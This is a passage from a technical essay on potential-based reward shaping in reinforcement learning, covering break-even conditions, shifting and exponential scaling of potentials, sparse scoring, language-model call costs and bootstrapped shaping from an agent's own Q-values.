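The robot has made progress and receives a penalty. To find the rise δ that breaks even, set the shaping reward to zero:

γ(Φ + δ) − Φ = 0, so δ = Φ(1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.99, the potential must rise by about 1% of its current value at each step for the shaping reward to be positive. That is 0.001 at a potential of 0.1 and 0.008 at 0.8, so the robot has to advance faster as it gets closer to finishing. Müller and Kudenko write that positive potentials cause more trouble where the potential is low, but their formula implies the opposite.

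If the score rises evenly from 0 to 1 over N moves, the shaping reward is positive only while the potential is below 99/N. In a task of 200 moves, almost every move in the second half earns a penalty. In a task of 500 moves, about four fifths of all moves do.

Standing still at 0.8 costs 0.008, so the slow move is still better by 0.005, and an agent with accurate Q-values would choose it. The harm comes earlier, when the agent compares an action it has tried once with actions it hasn't tried. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, the first Q-learning update raises an action's estimate only if its total reward, base and shaping together, exceeds

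(1 − γ)Q₀.

With Q₀ = 0, the useful move's estimate falls below those of the untried actions, so the robot tries all of them before repeating the move. Starting lower, at Q₀ = −1, can be worse because the threshold is then −0.01. At that threshold, even standing still raises its own estimate, so the robot may keep standing still until a random exploratory action moves it.

### Shifting and scaling the potential

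One remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every nonterminal state. Adding b/(γ − 1) increases the reward for every move by b, except for moves that end the episode, because terminal potentials must stay at zero. Müller and Kudenko recommend

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where r is the base reward for an ordinary move. The first update then raises an action's estimate exactly when its shaping reward under the original potential is positive.

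This corrects for the starting values and the base reward, but a rise from 0.800 to 0.805 still counts as a loss. Lowering the potential by a further 1 turns the reward for that move into +0.007, but it also gives the robot +0.002 for standing still at 0.8 and +0.001 for slipping back to 0.799. No shift gets the sign right everywhere, because positive potentials penalize small improvements and negative ones reward small setbacks.

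Müller and Kudenko tested the recommended shift on a grid with γ = 0.95 and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When the base reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only agents with the matching shift learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

The results were less reliable when the base reward was −1 per move. The matching shift then lowers every potential by about 20, so the agent receives a large positive reward when an episode ends, even by timing out. Some agents found the goal quickly, while others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. The optimal policy was still to reach the goal, but those agents did not find it in the time available.

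They also tested shifts with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In cart-pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps the pole up, the agent learned faster with b at or below zero than without shaping, while positive values of b ruined performance. A positive b rewards the agent for ending the episode, which here means dropping the pole. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and the agent loses 1 per step, b = 1 worked best, as the formula predicts. The untrained network's starting values mattered little because they usually lay between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 they would change b by at most 0.01.

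Multiplying the potential by a constant doesn't help with slow progress, because it multiplies both the rise in potential and the rise needed to break even by the same factor. Scale matters mainly at the end of the episode, where the potential must stay below the goal reward, as it does in VLM-PBRS, for the last move to earn a positive reward.

An exponential scale does help. Müller and Kudenko replace Φ with 32^Φ, so that equal improvements multiply the potential by equal factors. The break-even rise is then

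ln(1/γ) / ln 32 = 0.0029

at every level. Dividing by 32 to keep the potential at or below 1, the move from 0.800 to 0.805 earns +0.004. But below a score of about 0.29 the original scale has the smaller break-even rise, so the exponential one is worse for an agent that makes slow progress at the start.

### Scoring less often

Scoring only every tenth state looks like another remedy, because ten slow moves add up to a visible improvement. Suppose the score goes from 0.800 to 0.850 in ten moves. A program that pays nothing for the first nine moves and γ times the new score minus the old one for the tenth gives the agent

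0.99 × 0.850 − 0.800 = +0.042.

Applying a one-move discount to a shaping reward that spans ten moves breaks the telescoping sum. An agent that stays forever in a state with a potential of 0.8 should lose 0.8 in total, but it loses only 0.08, so it keeps most of the shaping reward it earned for getting there. If potentials were scored out of 10 and the reward for reaching the goal were 1, the agent would earn more by standing still than by finishing.

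The correct method is to let each unscored state inherit the last score. The first nine moves then earn −0.008 each and the tenth earns +0.042. Discounted to the start of the block, they add up to

0.99¹⁰ × 0.850 − 0.800 = −0.031.

If the episode ends between two scores, the potential drops to zero as usual. The agent should also see the last score and the time since it was given. Otherwise, it may fail to distinguish between visits to the same state that have different potentials.

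Scoring less often therefore saves model calls but does not remove the penalty, and the agent has more trouble telling which of the ten actions helped. The penalty would disappear if each decision lasted ten time steps and the discount applied once per decision. But this is equivalent to raising the discount per time step from 0.99 to 0.999, which changes the base task. That change may be sensible, but the designer should make it because the task calls for it, not to make the advice look better.

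### The most that a fixed potential can give

Wiewiora showed that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the learner's starting values, which limits how much even a perfect potential can help. The potential gives one initial guess about each state, and experience gradually overwrites it. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry in the value table keeps about 0.5% of its own starting value after fifty updates.

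The guess also can't favour one action over another in the same state. Suppose Φ equals the optimal value function V* and the Q-values start at zero. Every action in a state then looks equally good at first, and the agent has to try an action to see whether its value falls. The 25-by-25 grid where Müller and Kudenko tested this potential has 1,296 pairs of a cell and a wrong action, and a greedy agent may choose each pair once before ruling them all out. This is much better than exploring without guidance, but a language model that can identify the right action could spare the agent those trials too, and a potential over states can't convey that information.

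Müller and Kudenko reduced these trials by starting the Q-values very slightly below zero, so that an optimal action, whose shaped reward is exactly zero, rose above the untried ones as soon as the agent took it. (The paper gives the starting value as 0.01, but its argument requires −0.01.)

Shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged only in comparison with an agent whose starting values already include the potential. Compared with an agent that starts at zero, it can make learning much faster or slower. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) is therefore too general when it concludes from the equivalence that shaping does not change efficiency. The paper also cites a more useful result by Dann and colleagues, who found that efficiency depends on how optimistic the starting values are relative to the potential when agents explore by taking occasional random actions.

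For a task with few states, Wiewiora suggests initializing the Q-table with the potential instead of adding a shaping reward. With a language model, the program could query the model when the agent first reaches a state and enter the score as the initial value of every action in that state. This avoids the mistake of leaving the discount factor out of the shaping reward.

### Where neural networks differ

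*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states the equivalence only for learners that use tables. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so a designer cannot set the starting values directly. Pretraining the network to output Φ only approximates the potential, and later updates for one state change the estimates for others.

The exact match still holds if a program adds a fixed Φ(s) to the network's output and trains the sum on the base reward alone. The error at each update is then the same as for a network trained on shaped rewards. Since Φ does not depend on the network's weights, the changes to the weights are the same too. The match is lost when the program tries to put Φ into the weights instead.

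In either version, the network has to learn the difference between the true Q-values and Φ. If Φ is close to the true values, that difference is small and smooth. But if a language model's score jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 because one phrase in the description changes, the network has to learn a matching drop of 0.3 there. This may be harder than learning the original values. On the other hand, Wiewiora notes that the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's own network could not represent.

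Potential-based shaping sometimes performs poorly for a different reason. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) reports that it struggled even with advice that rewarded exactly the optimal actions. Bahrpeyma takes findings from this work as evidence that shaping can harm learning even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is true in general, but the paper used the advice's ratings of actions directly as a potential over actions. With ratings of 1 for right actions and 0 for wrong ones, and γ = 0.99, a right action followed by another right action earns −0.01, while a wrong action followed by a right one earns +0.99. These rewards favor wrong actions unless the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action. The result is therefore weak evidence about potentials over states.

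### Counting the model calls

A language model is slow compared with most simulators, so the number of calls to it often determines whether a method is practical. The table gives the number of calls for one million environment steps under several schemes, and the total time if the calls run sequentially and take one second each.

| Scheme | Model calls | Time at one second per call |
|---|---|---|
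| Score both states of every move | 2,000,000 | 23 days |
| Score each new state and save the result | 1,000,000 | 12 days |
| Score every tenth state | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Score each distinct state once, on a 25-by-25 grid | 624 | 10 minutes |
| Train a small network on 20 labels every 4,000 steps | about 5,000 | 80 minutes |
| Have the model write a scoring program | 1 | – |

(The second row also needs one extra call per episode for the starting state.)

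Caching scores works well when states recur. The grid has 624 states besides the goal, so the number of scores needed doesn't grow with longer training. A robot's joint angles and positions are continuous, so its exact state rarely recurs and cached scores would almost never be reused. The program can instead round these values and give the same score to all states that round to the same values. The score is still a function of the state, so the guarantee holds, but a move that doesn't change the rounded values is treated like standing still and earns a small penalty.

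Training a small network on sampled labels avoids this problem, because the network can score states that the language model has never seen. The count of 5,000 comes from VLM-PBRS's schedule. When Müller and Kudenko varied the number of labels per batch, 5 gave the worst results on all four tasks, while 10, 20 and 40 made little difference. Using 10 would cut the count to about 2,500. The older RL-VLM-F uses 40 labels per batch and a second model call to extract each answer, so it would make about 20,000 calls on the same schedule.

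These savings shift some of the work to relabelling and storage. VLM-PBRS relabels its 200,000 stored moves after each retraining, which takes roughly 45 million evaluations of the small network over a million steps. Each evaluation takes far less compute than a call to a language model, but the program also has to store the images.

Whether any of this overhead matters depends on how long an environment step takes. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second finishes a million of them in 17 minutes, so 80 minutes of labelling is worthwhile only if it saves several million steps. A real robot that makes one move per second needs 12 days for the same million. A model could score every state while the robot moves, and a method that halved the number of steps would save nearly a week.

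### Describing states in words

A language model that takes text as input needs a written description of each state, and the designer has to write the program that produces it. Müller and Kudenko list this among the main drawbacks of text-based methods because the work has to be repeated for each new environment. The robot arm in Meta-World outputs 18 numbers per step, and the one in Franka Kitchen outputs 59. The designer must decide which numbers to mention and how to put them into words.

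The language model cannot use information the description leaves out. If the description is only that a drawer is "partly open", the model has no basis for scoring a nearly open drawer higher than one that has barely moved. The robot then gets no credit for pulling until the wording changes. Printing exact coordinates avoids this but makes it harder for the model to judge the situation. Longer descriptions also raise the price of every call. At 300 tokens each, a million descriptions contain 300 million tokens.

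Using images removes the need for a description but still requires some manual work. Müller and Kudenko deleted coloured markers from the Meta-World images in case they distracted the model. For Franka Kitchen, they added a longer prompt that described the task and reworded two goals to specify the burner and the light switch's location. A single fixed camera also loses depth information, so some pairs of images may not show which state is closer to the goal.

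### A potential without language

Bootstrapped reward shaping needs no language model. Adamczyk and colleagues take the potential from the agent's own current value estimates:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over actions and η sets the strength. The agent has already calculated these estimates, so the method requires changing one line of code in a standard program. Bahrpeyma rates the overhead of such methods as low and that of methods using large pretrained models as very high, although these ratings are judgements and not measurements.

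It may seem odd that an agent could learn faster from its own estimates, which contain nothing new. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simple algorithm that learns only state values, the shaping has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. For Q-learning, the estimates converge to

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) × η/(1 + η).

In the corridor, with η = 2, the estimate for going on from B to the goal falls from 1 to 0.33, and the estimate for going back falls from 0.81 to 0.14. The gap between them is still 0.19, but it is now much larger relative to the values, which may make it easier for a neural network to distinguish the actions.

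Adamczyk and colleagues tested the method with DQN on 40 Atari games, training for 10 million steps with five runs per setting. They tried six positive values of η in each game and compared the best one with no shaping. Shaping raised scores by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubling them in 5 of those, and lowered them in 6 others. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human level. Values of η near 2 worked best overall. The gain from a single value fixed in advance would probably be smaller, because choosing the best of six after seeing the results favours the shaped agents.

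Searching for η also takes computing time. At an estimated 100 steps per second, one run takes 28 hours, so trying six values once each in a new game takes about a week. Outside Atari, the method helped on a simple pendulum swing-up task, made at most a slight difference for a one-legged hopping robot, and brought no significant improvement for a simulated humanoid.

The convergence proof covers only a small part of this range. It applies to the tabular case and requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The η that worked best in Atari was about 400 times larger than this limit.

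A state whose only action leads to a goal worth 1 shows where the difficulty comes from. In the proof, each update completely replaces the old value V, here with 1 − ηV. With η = 2, the value goes from 0 to 1, −1, 3 and so on without converging. If each update instead moves V only a tenth of the way toward 1 − ηV, it converges to 1/3. Practical programs take small steps like this, which may be why large values of η work, but nobody seems to have proved it for neural networks.

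Researchers also disagree about how to keep training stable. Many programs maintain a second, slowly changing copy of the network, and Bahrpeyma suggests calculating the potential from this copy as a safeguard. Adamczyk and colleagues found that doing so removed the benefit, so they had to use the rapidly changing network.

The method's main weakness is that it can't guide the agent toward a goal it has never reached. If the base reward is zero everywhere except at the goal and all Q-values start at zero, the potential stays zero until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent explores as it would without shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues tested a grid with rare rewards, where a suitable η reduced the number of iterations by about 20%. But they solved the grid with full knowledge of its rules, so the experiment does not show that the method helps an agent find a goal. A language model can give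 useful scores before the first success, which is the strongest reason to use one.

No published study appears to compare the two kinds of potential. Adamczyk and colleagues compare their agents only with unshaped ones, and the experiments with VLM-PBRS do not include bootstrapped shaping. A fair test would give both the same learner, the same store of past moves and the same computing budget, and report separately how long each agent took to first reach the goal and how long it then took to learn the task. The language model should help most in the first period, and the agent's own estimates should become useful in the second. An agent could also use both, because the sum of two potentials is itself a potential.
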